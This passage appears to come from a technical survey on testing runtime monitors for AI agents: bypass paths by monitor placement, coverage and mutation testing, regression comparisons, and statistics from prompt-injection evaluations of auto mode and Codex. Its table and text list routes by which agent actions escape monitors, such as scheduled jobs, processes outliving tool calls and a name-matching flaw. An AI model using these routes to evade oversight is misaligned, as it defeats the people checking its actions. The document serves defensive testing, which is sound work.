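| Tool that changes only the harness's memory | bypassed | bypassed | checked | bypassed |
| Direct file or network operation by the harness | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Program that runs within a tool call | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked |
| Direct network connection | bypassed | prevented | bypassed | checked |
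| Request through a local helper service | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Tool call over HTTP | checked | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool call over a pipe to a local server | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool call over another local connection | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
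| Delegation to a subagent | depends | depends | depends | checked |
| Job for a scheduler or system service | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | depends |
| Process that outlives its tool call | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Model output that takes effect without a tool call | bypassed | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Protocol request other than a tool call | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
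| Request from a tool server back to the harness | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |

A monitor placed anywhere above the kernel misses actions taken through five paths: direct operations by the harness, local helper services, scheduled jobs, processes that outlive their tool call, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. A tester can use the full list as a checklist, finding out for each path whether the agent can take it, whether the monitor detects it and, if not, whether anything else blocks it.

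On these five paths, combining placements above the kernel adds information but no coverage, as Toyoda and colleagues conclude. Their conclusion does not hold in general because, by their own analysis, a gateway can check some protocol requests that a control inside the harness misses, and its network filter can prevent direct connections.

### Comparing the control's record with the kernel's

To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran a fixed list of 15 actions under each placement. They replayed the actions through a real harness without a language model, so every run was the same. A separate kernel sensor recorded what happened, and guardscope classified each action by comparing that record with the control's log.

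Before each measurement, guardscope sends an action that the policy must deny, and it starts counting only once the control has refused the action and logged the refusal. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would produce false bypasses. Guardscope counts a denial only if the kernel's record shows that the action didn't happen.

Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The harness's permission system combined with a gateway checked all seven, but none of the other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, read credentials or opened network connections outside the tool-call channel. ActPlane, a control that enforces rules in the kernel, checked none of the tool calls. It checked seven of the other eight actions, allowing six and blocking one. All of these controls together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, though Toyoda and colleagues didn't run that combination.

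ActPlane's result shows that the kernel column in the table is an upper limit on what a control sees. Tool calls pass through the kernel, but a control sees them only if its developers have attached a check at the right point.

The 15 actions cover only four of the 15 paths: direct operations, direct network connections, and tool calls over HTTP and over pipes. All the "depends" entries therefore come from analysis alone. So does most of the main finding, because the runs included only one of the five escaping paths, direct operations. The researchers developed the list of paths in discussions with two AI models, and it may be incomplete. The runs also don't measure how often agents take each path in ordinary work. "Checked" means only that the action reached the control, which may still have made the wrong decision about it.

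### Breadth of view and knowledge of content

A control in the kernel covers the most ways an agent can act but receives the least information about each action. When an agent reads a file, for example, a gateway receives the whole request, including the tool's name and arguments. A harness's permission system also receives the session and turn the request belongs to. The kernel records only the file's path and the process that opened it, and this record is mixed in with those of unrelated programs.

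In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects supply to agents. They estimated that a kernel-level control could enforce 45% of the rules: 29% concern a single event, such as running a particular command, and 16% concern the order of events or the flow of data. Another 38% depend on what a file contains, and the remaining 17% concern the agent's reasoning or style.

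An agent produced 114 recorded violations of 38 rules that the kernel can enforce. One third broke a rule directly through a tool call, and the rest did so indirectly, through a script or a harmless-looking file. Three controls that check tool calls detected between 34% and 40% of the violations, while ActPlane detected 77.2%. All the systems detected direct violations about equally well, but the tool-level controls caught almost none of those in harmless-looking files. These results show which kinds of violations each control misses, but they don't estimate how many it would miss in use, because Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of violations.

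In a second test, an agent running without a control behaved unsafely on 106 of 361 workplace tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these. In the other 28, the harm lay in a message, the content of a file, or a change inside a service such as a database, which ActPlane's view from the kernel does not cover. ActPlane also intervened on 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

When a monitor checks an agent matters as well as where. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists seven points at which a system can check an agent, including when the agent forms a plan, chooses a tool, fills in the arguments and receives a response. Most existing systems check the tool call as it leaves the agent, when the action is about to happen and the system has less information about what the agent intended.

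### States and transitions

For a small rule, a tester can count every combination of state and event, as in the 35 above. A system of several agents needs a different set of items to cover. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) count the agents, the tools each agent may use, the tools it must not use, and the hand-overs between agents. One of their examples is an airline's customer service with three agents and two tools. The booking agent may change a seat, but the agent that answers general questions may not. The tests must cover 13 items: three agents, two permitted uses of a tool, four forbidden uses and four hand-overs.

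They applied this to ten systems. A language model wrote requests designed to trigger each item, with up to five attempts per item.

| Item | Total | Triggered | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Permitted use of a tool | 65 | 45 | 69.2% |
| Hand-over | 41 | 31 | 75.6% |
| Forbidden use of a tool | 248 | 23 | 9.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 permitted uses and 36 of 48 hand-overs, but the results for the ten systems add up to lower totals. Most of the untriggered items were two or more hand-overs away from the starting agent, or belonged to agents with overlapping roles.

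A low share in the last row is good news about the agents, which seldom tried a forbidden tool, but it is less useful for testing a monitor. In the other 225 cases, the agent didn't attempt the targeted call. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that the absence of a forbidden call doesn't show that the restriction works, so these runs provide no evidence that a gate would have blocked the call. A tester can check this by sending the forbidden call straight to the gate, much as guardscope replays its actions.

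Coverage figures also depend on how coarsely testers divide the set of actions. *AgentAssay* (2026) calculates separate figures for tools, paths, states, boundary values and models. If an agent has ten tools and the tests call three, tool coverage is 30%. A tool that the tests call once with a trivial input counts as much as one they call with many different inputs.

Coverage of whole runs is harder to measure, because nobody can list all the action sequences an agent might produce. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) treats it as an open problem to define what makes a sequence acceptable and how many sequences a test suite should cover. Search methods such as adaptive stress testing can find rare sequences, but they don't provide a total to measure coverage against.

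Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, use a relative measure instead. They turned the cases in an existing safety benchmark into a short list of rules, gave these to an agent, and then generated new scenarios with the same tools. They counted a scenario as uncovered by the benchmark if the agent still behaved unsafely under all the rules. Across three benchmarks and 12 environments, more than 20% of the new scenarios were uncovered. The share grew as they generated more scenarios, so they report a curve and don't claim to have found everything. The measure probably overstates the gap somewhat, because an agent may also ignore a rule that does apply.

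### How thoroughly developers test agent software

Developers have used code coverage for decades, and it doesn't require a new definition of what to count. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured it for ten widely used open-source agents. They focused on harness code that depends on a model's output, such as the code that reads a proposed tool call and determines whether it runs. On average, the developers' tests ran 44.3% of this code's lines and 41.2% of its branches. Line coverage ranged from 5.4% for RD-Agent, which automates research and development, to 92.8% for the coding agent Kimi Code.

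Xiong and colleagues then examined a random sample of 700 decision points in this code. The tests tried every outcome at 25.6% of them and only some outcomes at 24.6%, and never reached the other 49.9%. Coverage varied with what the decision was about. The rows below overlap because the researchers classified each decision in three ways.

| Decisions about | Share with every outcome tested |
|---|---:|
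| Policy, such as whether an action may run | 50.0% |
| Handling of tool calls | 38.2% |
| The agent's accumulated context | 21.7% |
| Text or other content the model generated | 17.7% |
| Recovery from errors | 17.6% |
| Coordination of the agent's steps | 14.3% |

Tool calls follow a fixed format, so developers can easily write and vary valid examples. Decisions about context are harder to test because they depend on earlier events in the run, which the test must first recreate. A monitor's block counters and stored approvals also depend on earlier events, so developers may well neglect to test them too. Kimi Code's developers had made such tests easier by writing reusable stand-ins for model responses, tools and servers.

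The figure that applies most closely to a monitor's own code is the 50% for policy decisions, which is based on only 30 cases. Xiong and colleagues suggest that it is high because a test can replace the policy with a stand-in that returns "allow" or "block" on demand. Such a test shows that the harness enforces the decision, but not whether the real policy would return the right one.

### A coverage gate before release

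*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) makes coverage a condition for release. An identified monitor must have scored every risky step in a test run. If it missed one, the run doesn't count as a pass and the gate blocks the release.

A program uses the run's record to check which actions the monitor saw. The record must name the monitor, and a step counts as monitored only if a numerical suspicion score is stored with its tool calls. The development team decides which steps are risky. If the team doesn't choose, every step with a tool call counts as risky.

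Solozobov illustrates the gate with two invented runs of a payments agent, each with three risky steps. In the first, the monitor scores all three steps and the run passes. In the second, it scores only one, so coverage is 33.3%. The gate blocks the release and lists the two unscored steps, a money transfer and a record deletion. The records of both runs name the same monitor, so a check only for the monitor's presence would pass both.

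The gate does not establish what the monitor saw, which could be the agent's actions, its reasoning, both, or a filtered version. Solozobov's design includes a field to record this, but the released program records only which monitor was used. If the agent runs "make clean", a monitor that saw only those two words gets the same credit as one that saw which files the command deleted.

As Solozobov states, the gate also does not test whether the monitor was right. A monitor that gave every step a suspicion score of zero would pass.

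The result also depends on which steps are counted. If a script deletes a file and the record contains only the command that started the script, the gate checks only whether the monitor scored that command. A team can also raise its coverage by declaring fewer steps risky. With auto mode, for example, the team would have to decide whether ordinary file edits count as risky. Guardscope's comparison with the kernel's record could reveal actions missing from the count, but the team would still have to judge which ones are risky.

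### Coverage as a target

The main argument for coverage targets is that they expose what nobody has tested. Xiong and colleagues wrote a program that generates tests for the code that existing tests don't reach. It found 122 faults in the latest versions of the agents they studied. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time they submitted their paper. Kahani and Bagherzadeh also found their 23 forbidden tool calls by working through a list of untested restrictions. Ordinary tests of whether an agent completes its task could have missed those calls.

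A test can exercise a piece of code, or a state, without detecting a fault there. When Xiong and colleagues planted small faults in the ten agents, about 26% of the faults went undetected even though the tests ran the faulty code. Kahani and Bagherzadeh found a similar weakness in their own method. When they made a tool return malformed data, the agent sometimes invented a plausible answer from it. The test still passed, because it checked only that the agent had tried the tool, that the program hadn't crashed and that the reply didn't show the raw error.

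A team that has to reach a target can easily write tests of this kind. Suppose the three-level monitor's test with the expired approval checks only that the program finishes without an error. The test still brings branch coverage to 100%. If a programmer later removes the staleness check, the destructive action runs on an expired approval and the test still passes.

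## Regression tests and deliberately planted faults

A monitor can fail even when nobody has edited its code, because its verdicts depend on models, prompts and tools that other people change. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists new model releases, edited prompt templates and updated reference documents as changes that can alter a product's behaviour without any visible change to its code. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, note that successive model releases can drift in behaviour even while their overall capability improves, and they recommend reporting that drift separately.

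After each change, engineers rerun regression tests to check that behaviour that was correct before is still correct. Which tests they need to rerun depends on what changed.

| Change | How it can break the monitor | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New agent model | The agent uses commands that no earlier test contained | New live runs, with newly labelled actions |
| New judge model | The same action receives a different verdict | Replay of all labelled actions |
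| Changed judge prompt | A rule added for one danger shifts verdicts on other actions | The same replay, with special attention to harmless actions |
| New tool | Its calls bypass the monitor, or the monitor misreads them | Checks of each path, and of the program that turns calls into events |
| Altered policy | The expected verdicts are out of date | Review of the expected verdicts, then a replay |

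A new tool's name alone can cause a monitor to authorise risky actions. Under the "ack" pattern from the AgentDojo replay, calls to a new tool named "pack_files" would have counted as approvals because the name contains "ack".

### What the suite contains

A regression suite for a monitor starts with dangerous actions that the monitor or its users once let through, such as the branch deletions in Anthropic's incident log. It also needs cases on both sides of every limit. In Ferrando's incident-response example, an approval six steps old must still allow a repair, and one seven steps old must not.

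Harmless test cases matter as much as dangerous ones, because a monitor that blocks everything passes any test that includes only dangerous actions. The most useful harmless cases closely resemble dangerous ones. For example, auto mode should allow a force-push if the user asks for it and names the branch.

Some faults appear only over several steps, so the suite also needs tests that run whole sequences. For the three-level monitor, one sequence is to promote the agent, approve a destructive action, demote the agent, promote it again and then request the action. The monitor must block the request because the demotion cancelled the approval.

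Testers keep all these cases frozen so that they can compare versions. But frozen cases gradually stop resembling the agent's work, so testers also need to label a fresh sample of recent actions for each release. If the miss rate stays at 5% on the frozen cases and rises to 15% on the fresh ones, the frozen cases no longer represent what the agent does.

Engineers should run the whole suite after each edit, even one that fixes a single known failure, because the fix can make something else worse. In the system described in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes itself a new rule after a failure. A separate program then replays up to three failed cases and up to two successful ones, and rejects the rule if any score falls by 0.05 or more. Of the 383 rules rejected after a replay, 211 (55%) had fixed the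 failure but made something else worse.

That figure leaves out the accepted rules, so it doesn't mean that half of all fixes do damage. Some of the drops may also be due to chance, because agents' results vary between runs. The rules steer an agent rather than a monitor, but engineers add rules to a judge's prompt in much the same way. Rules that are harmless individually can conflict, so Tayebati and colleagues also replay all their cases with every accepted rule in force.

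### Verdicts that vary between runs

A monitor that uses a language model can give different verdicts on the same action, so testers need to run each case several times. Testers do better to record how often the monitor blocks each case than to take a majority vote. If a monitor blocks a dangerous command two times out of three, a majority vote counts the command as blocked, but in use the monitor checks the command only once and lets it through a third of the time.

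*AgentAssay* uses repeated trials to reach one of three verdicts. It calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true success rate in about 95% of such experiments. The test passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. If a monitor must block a certain action at least 85% of the time and does so in 90% of trials, it passes only if the lower end of the interval is at least 85%.

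| Blocked | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---:|---:|---|
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

Two hundred trials per case is a lot, so AgentAssay also offers a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a tester wants to distinguish a block rate of 90% from one of 80%, accepting a 5% risk of failing the better monitor and a 10% risk of passing the worse one. The test keeps a running score:

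- each block adds ln(0.8 / 0.9) ≈ −0.12;
- each miss adds ln(0.2 / 0.1) ≈ +0.69;
- the monitor passes when the score reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches +2.89.

One miss therefore counts against the monitor as much as almost six blocks count for it. A monitor that blocks the action every time passes after 20 trials, and one that misses it every time fails after five. AgentAssay reports an average of 52 trials if the true rate is 90% and 34 if it is 80%, compared with 109 for a test of fixed length. The figure of 34 looks like a mistake, since the paper's formula gives about 54 trials in both cases, which is half as many as the fixed-length test needs.

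AgentAssay then combines the verdicts into a release decision. The release goes ahead if every test passes and coverage is high enough, and stops if any test fails. If the results are inconclusive or coverage is too low, a person decides. If each of 50 tests had a 5% chance of failing a sound system, two or three would fail by luck, so AgentAssay requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows.

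AgentAssay recommends at most 30 trials per case for routine use, which it describes as enough to detect falls of 15 percentage points or more. Testing a monitor often requires detecting smaller falls. By AgentAssay's formula, detecting a fall in the block rate from 98% to 96% would take about 1,240 trials of each version.

### Comparing two versions case by case

That number is so high partly because the formula treats the old and new versions' results as independent samples. If both versions judge the same cases, testers can pair the results and use McNemar's test, the standard method, which looks only at the cases where the versions disagree.

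*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates it with 20 problems. A new method solves 8 that the old one got wrong, fails on 1 that the old one got right, and agrees with the old one on the other 11. If neither method were better, each of the nine disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would be:

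2 × (1 + 9) / 2⁹ ≈ 0.039

In one of the 512 possible outcomes, all nine disagreements favour the new method, and in nine others, exactly eight do. The factor of 2 accounts for equally uneven splits against the new method. By convention, a probability below 5% counts as evidence of a real difference.

With 25 or more disagreements, *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) uses an approximation:

(|fixes − breaks| − 1)² / (fixes + breaks)

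A result above 3.84 corresponds to a probability below 5%.

A team that updates a monitor mainly wants to know whether it got worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version of the test for that question. Even this version needs at least five new misses with no fixes to reach the 5% level, because four with no fixes would happen by chance one time in 16. It therefore can't confirm a regression from a single new miss, however serious. For actions that the monitor must never allow, a team needs a separate rule, such as stopping the release after any new miss that recurs when testers repeat the case.

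Repeated trials don't increase the number of cases in this test, because ten verdicts on the same action tend to be similar. Running 100 cases ten times each gives much less information than running 1,000 different cases.

### An update to auto mode

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, compared two versions of auto mode's classifier in this way. In a two-week pilot, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared a set of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on a separate set that Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

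The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared and held-out sets combined. That average includes attacks Anthropic had already seen, so the held-out result is better evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks. Apollo built the attacks to find weak points, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic. In its account of the pilot, Anthropic doesn't report the number of attacks or whether false alarms increased. The false-alarm rate matters because any classifier can miss fewer attacks by blocking more of everything.

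A hypothetical suite of 1,000 dangerous cases, of which the old version missed 12%, illustrates what the two held-out rates can mean.

| | New version blocks | New version misses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old version blocked | 862 | 18 | 880 |
| Old version missed | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

The miss rate falls from 12% to 7.8%. McNemar's test gives (60 − 18 − 1)² / 78 ≈ 21.6, so a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a million. But the new version lets through 18 dangerous actions that the old one blocked, and these make up almost a quarter of its misses.

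The new misses may also fall mostly on one kind of action. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 cases are database deletions, of which the old version missed 4. If the update fixes one of these misses and adds 12 new ones, the miss rate for database deletions rises from 10% to 37.5%, even though the miss rate across all cases still clearly improves. McNemar's test on those 40 cases gives a p-value of 0.003, which would be strong evidence of a change for the worse even if the testers had checked ten groups of cases and picked out the worst. A company whose agents work mainly on databases would be worse off after the update.

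Whether such an update helps at all depends on how good the monitor was before. If m is the old miss rate, the update reduces misses only when:

0.5 × m > 0.02 × (1 − m)

This holds when m is above about 3.8%. A classifier that had missed 2% of attacks would miss about 3% after an update with the same two rates.

Some verdicts may change for reasons unrelated to the update. Suppose the old classifier always blocks 840 of the 1,000 cases, always misses 80, and blocks each of the remaining 80 half the time. On average, one run misses 120 cases. A second run would catch 20 of those and miss 20 that the first run caught, so the classifier would appear to catch 17% of its earlier misses and lose 2.3% of its earlier catches. A 2% loss can therefore be pure chance, but catching half of the earlier misses would be much too large a gain to explain this way. Testers can check for chance variation by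 running the old version twice and comparing the results before they compare it with the new version.

### Changes that pass-or-fail results miss

An update can change how a system works without changing how often it passes its tests. AgentAssay checks for such changes with a behavioural fingerprint, 14 numbers that summarise a run. They include how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, whether it recovered from errors and what the run cost. A statistical test compares the average fingerprints of the old and new versions.

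AgentAssay tested ten combinations of model and task type. The fingerprints detected 86% of changes with about 20 trials per check, while comparing pass rates detected none, even with 100 trials. That many trials should often reveal a sizeable fall in the pass rate, so the changes presumably affected how the agents worked more than how often they succeeded. The paper also reports 94% detection at no cost by analysing only recorded runs. But it acknowledges elsewhere that a new version has no recorded runs, so engineers can't check one for free.

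For a monitor, a comparable fingerprint could include the share of actions that reach each tier, the share it blocks, and how often the agent retries after a block. These measures need no labels, so they are easy to track every day. They can reveal a change, but not whether it is for the worse. If blocks double after a new agent model is introduced, the agent may be attempting more dangerous actions, or the monitor may be raising more false alarms about unfamiliar commands. Testers have to label a sample of the blocked actions to find out which.

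### Planting faults to test the tests

None of these comparisons helps if the suite has no test that depends on the part that broke. Testers can look for such gaps with mutation testing. They run the suite on mutants, which are copies of the system that each contain one small planted fault. The mutation score is the share of mutants that at least one test detects.

The three tests from the section on coverage ran every branch of the three-level monitor's gate. They request a destructive action without an approval, immediately after an approval, and after the approval has expired. Five mutants of the monitor show which faults these tests would miss.

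| Planted fault | Detected by |
|---|---|
| The gate lets every request through | The requests without a valid approval |
| The gate blocks every request | The request straight after an approval |
| The gate ignores expiry | The request after expiry |
| A demotion leaves the approval valid | No test |
| A promotion cancels the approval | No test |

The score is 3 out of 5 despite full branch coverage, and it drops to 2 with the weaker expiry test that checks only for errors. Each undetected mutant also shows which test to add. The sequence that demotes the agent between approval and request would detect the fourth fault, and a second promotion between approval and request would detect the fifth.

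Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can detect them. Suppose the gate also checked that the agent is above level 0. Removing that check would not change the monitor's behavior, because a demotion to level 0 already cancels any approval. Testers leave such mutants out of the score. For a monitor this small, a model checker can find them by comparing every reachable state. The level check is still worth keeping, because it would block the request at level 0 if a later fault left an approval in place after a demotion.

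Testers can plant faults in a judge's prompt the same way, by deleting one instruction at a time. Because verdicts vary between runs, AgentAssay counts a mutant as detected if the test verdict flips, if the pass rate changes by more than chance would explain and by at least a set minimum, or if other features of the runs change measurably. If deleting auto mode's rule on force-pushes changed no results, either the suite would have no case that depends on the rule, or the classifier would reach the same verdicts without it.

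### Mutants of multi-agent systems

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted 14 kinds of fault in the ten systems from their coverage study. Examples include removing a hand-over between agents, connecting an agent to the wrong tool and deleting an agent's instructions. They tested 1,084 faulty versions, called mutants, in 29,601 agent runs, all with one model, gpt-4.1-mini. Each test ran three times on each mutant, and a fault counted as detected if at least two of the three runs differed from the original system's usual behaviour.

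The study compared three small test suites that imitate common practice with a full suite. The full suite has a test for every agent, permitted tool, forbidden tool and hand-over. The developer suite covers agents within two hand-overs of the start, the task suite has one or two tests per agent, and the random suite is a 10% sample of the full one. The table gives the mutation score on three criteria: whether the agents' use of tools and hand-overs changed, whether the outcome or order of steps changed, and whether an agent made a call that the original system forbids.

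| Suite | Tools and hand-overs | Outcome or steps | Forbidden call |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Developer | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Full | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mutants counted | 983 | 1,010 | 177 |

The full suite is guaranteed a perfect score, because a mutant counts only if some test in that suite detects it. The useful result is how many mutants the other suites miss. On the forbidden-call criterion, the best of them missed 78 of 177. The planted fault turns a prohibition into a permission in 116 of the 177 mutants, and redirects a permission to a tool the agent must not use in the other 61.

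Ordinary suites least often detected the faults that remove a prohibition without granting a permission, which are not among those 177. These faults remove the guard that intercepts a forbidden call, but the tool remains uncallable. Because no forbidden call can succeed, Kahani and Bagherzadeh score these mutants by outcome or steps instead. The developer suite detected 28% of them, the task suite 20% and the random suite 19%.

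In ordinary tests, agents do their jobs and seldom try a forbidden tool, so the result is the same with or without the guard. The full suite, however, includes a request aimed at every prohibition. Kahani and Bagherzadeh also suggest that agents rarely use a newly gained capability, but these mutants don't give them one. Losing the guard is like removing the redundant level check, because nothing goes wrong until another change makes the tool callable.

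There are three reasons to be cautious about the exact scores. The tests in the three small suites were chosen by fixed rules, so they may differ from what real developers write. The full suite is also much larger, with 13 tests for the airline example against 5 in the task suite, so part of the gap in scores comes from the number of tests. Chance can also add detections, because if an unchanged system departs from its usual behaviour in 20% of runs, at least two of three runs will do so about 10% of the time.

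A monitor's suite therefore needs a forbidden request for every prohibition, sent straight to the gate.

### Tests that preserve a fault

Writing that many tests takes time, and a language model can generate them from the existing code. But the expected result in a generated test is often whatever the code currently does. If the code is faulty, the test passes while the fault is there and fails once someone fixes it.

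In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often LLM-generated tests enforce existing faults in ordinary software. They planted faults in 145 past code changes to three Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty code, without seeing the correct version. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the model's tests enforced the fault, while 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. The rest gave the same result on both versions.

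In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so that an ordinary call raised an error. The generated test treated the error as the expected result. After all the later code changes in the study, 83% to 91% of such tests still accepted the fault. Most test generators would make this problem slightly worse, because they discard any test that fails on the current code, including those that reveal a fault.

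The study assumes that nobody reviews the generated tests, and it doesn't cover monitors. But the same thing can easily happen to a monitor if testers record its current verdicts as the expected ones. For example, a test generated from one of TRAP's slow declines would expect the agent to keep its level. If engineers later added the slower check that Shihab and colleagues suggest, the test would fail on the improved policy, and someone might mistake the improvement for a regression.

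Recorded verdicts are still useful for detecting changes. To show that a verdict is right, testers need an expected answer from another source, such as the written policy, a reviewed incident or a fault they planted.

### Suites that developers tune against

A suite with correct answers can also lose its value if developers keep using it to choose between versions. Suppose a team tries 20 wordings of a judge's prompt on 100 dangerous cases. Every wording has a true miss rate of 10%, and their errors are independent. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will miss only about 5 cases, so the team will believe it has halved the miss rate. In practice, different wordings tend to fail on the same cases, which makes this false improvement smaller but doesn't remove it.

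Similarly, Zabolotnii's hard gates reached a perfect score after an adjustment to one detector but did not repeat that score on the blind set.

Apollo avoided this by keeping the attacks it shared apart from those it used for the re-test. That protection lasts only until the developers act on the held-out results. Once Apollo describes a held-out attack to Anthropic and Anthropic fixes the weakness, the attack belongs in the regression suite, and the held-out set needs a replacement. The old case can still show whether that weakness has returned, but it can no longer help estimate how often the classifier misses new attacks.

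## How much a run of passed tests shows

Suppose testers assemble a held-out set of dangerous actions and the monitor blocks every one. Its measured miss rate is zero, but its true miss rate is probably higher. How much higher it could be depends on the number of cases and on assumptions about them that are harder to check.

### The zero-failure bound

If a monitor misses a share p of dangerous actions and the test cases are independent, it blocks all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A monitor with a miss rate of 2%, for example, has a 36% chance of a perfect score on 50 cases. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which the chance of a perfect score falls to 5%:

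(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| To show a miss rate below | Dangerous cases needed, with no miss |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A test that allows one miss needs 473 cases to show a miss rate below 1%. Testers have to choose that design before they start, because adding cases only after seeing a miss gives a bad monitor a second chance to pass.

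The test also rejects many monitors that meet the limit. A monitor with a miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes all 299 cases only 22% of the time. One with a miss rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time, so developers need a monitor much better than the limit to be fairly sure of passing.

Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the 95% describes the test. A monitor with a miss rate above 1% would pass at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular monitor's miss rate is below 1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test.

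Salako and Zhao also model results that are not independent, with a fixed probability that one failure is directly followed by another. If a monitor misses 1% of cases and half of its misses are directly followed by another miss, it has about a 22% chance of passing 299 cases, instead of 5%. Testers would need 591 cases to bring that chance back down to 5%. In the extreme case, where every result repeats the one before it, the monitor has a 99% chance of a perfect score however many cases the testers add.

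### Seventy-two attacks, ten times each

Anthropic commissioned an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against prompt injection in July 2026. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, in which planted text tried to make the agent leak data, commit financial fraud or help steal passwords. It ran each scenario ten times per model. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on.

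What the zero supports depends on the claim.

| Claim about one model | Independent results | 95% upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average success rate if someone repeats these 72 attacks | 720 | 0.4% |
| Average success rate of new attacks of the same kind | 72 | 4% |
| Success rate of one particular attack from the set | 10 | 26% |

The 0.4% figure suits claims about the test set itself, such as a comparison of two versions on the same attacks. It remains valid even if some attacks are stronger than others, provided the repeated runs are independent. Users are more likely to care about attacks nobody has tried yet. For those, ten runs of one scenario may amount to little more than one result, because a model that resists an attack once will often resist it again. The 4% figure allows for the worst case, in which all ten runs of a scenario end the same way. It also rests on the assumption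 that the 72 scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that matter.

These bounds apply only to the kinds of attack tested. The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested, whereas a real attacker can tune an attack against the current model and monitor. In August 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) reported that a security researcher had found an attack on auto mode with Opus 5 that the researcher said usually worked.

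Zero successful attacks is also weak evidence that the monitor works, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it comes to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, compared with none in 2,160 with auto mode. If auto mode had no effect, there would still be a one in four chance that both successes would occur in the runs without it.

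The same attacks gave a clearer measure of another monitor, the automatic review in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) succeeded with full access and 42 of 720 (5.83%) with automatic review. Enough attacks succeeded with full access for the monitor's effect to be visible. OpenAI has since released a new version of the monitor, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

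### Nine misses in 52 cases

When a monitor does miss some cases, testers can give a 95% confidence interval for its miss rate. One common version, the Wilson interval, is:

( r + z²/2n ± z × √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here r is the measured rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. Auto mode missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions, or about nine, which gives an interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

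That interval is too wide for most comparisons between versions. If a new version missed five of 52 fresh cases (9.6%), its interval would run from about 4% to 21%, and chance could easily produce the difference even if the two versions were equally good. Testers would need about 240 fresh cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 17% to 8.5%. Judging the same cases with both versions and applying McNemar's test usually requires fewer cases.

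Even a perfect score on 52 cases would show only that the miss rate is below 5.6%. Anthropic's set of 1,000 synthetic data leaks gives a narrower interval, about 4.4% to 7.3% around the measured 5.7%. But that interval applies to synthetic leaks, and testing more of them would not improve the estimate for real overeager actions.

### Very low failure rates

Suppose agents at a large company take a million actions a day, 1,000 of them dangerous. A monitor with a miss rate of 1% lets ten dangerous actions through every day. If the company can tolerate only one miss a year, the miss rate has to be below 1 in 365,000. To show that, the company would have to test the monitor on about 1.1 million dangerous actions without a miss.

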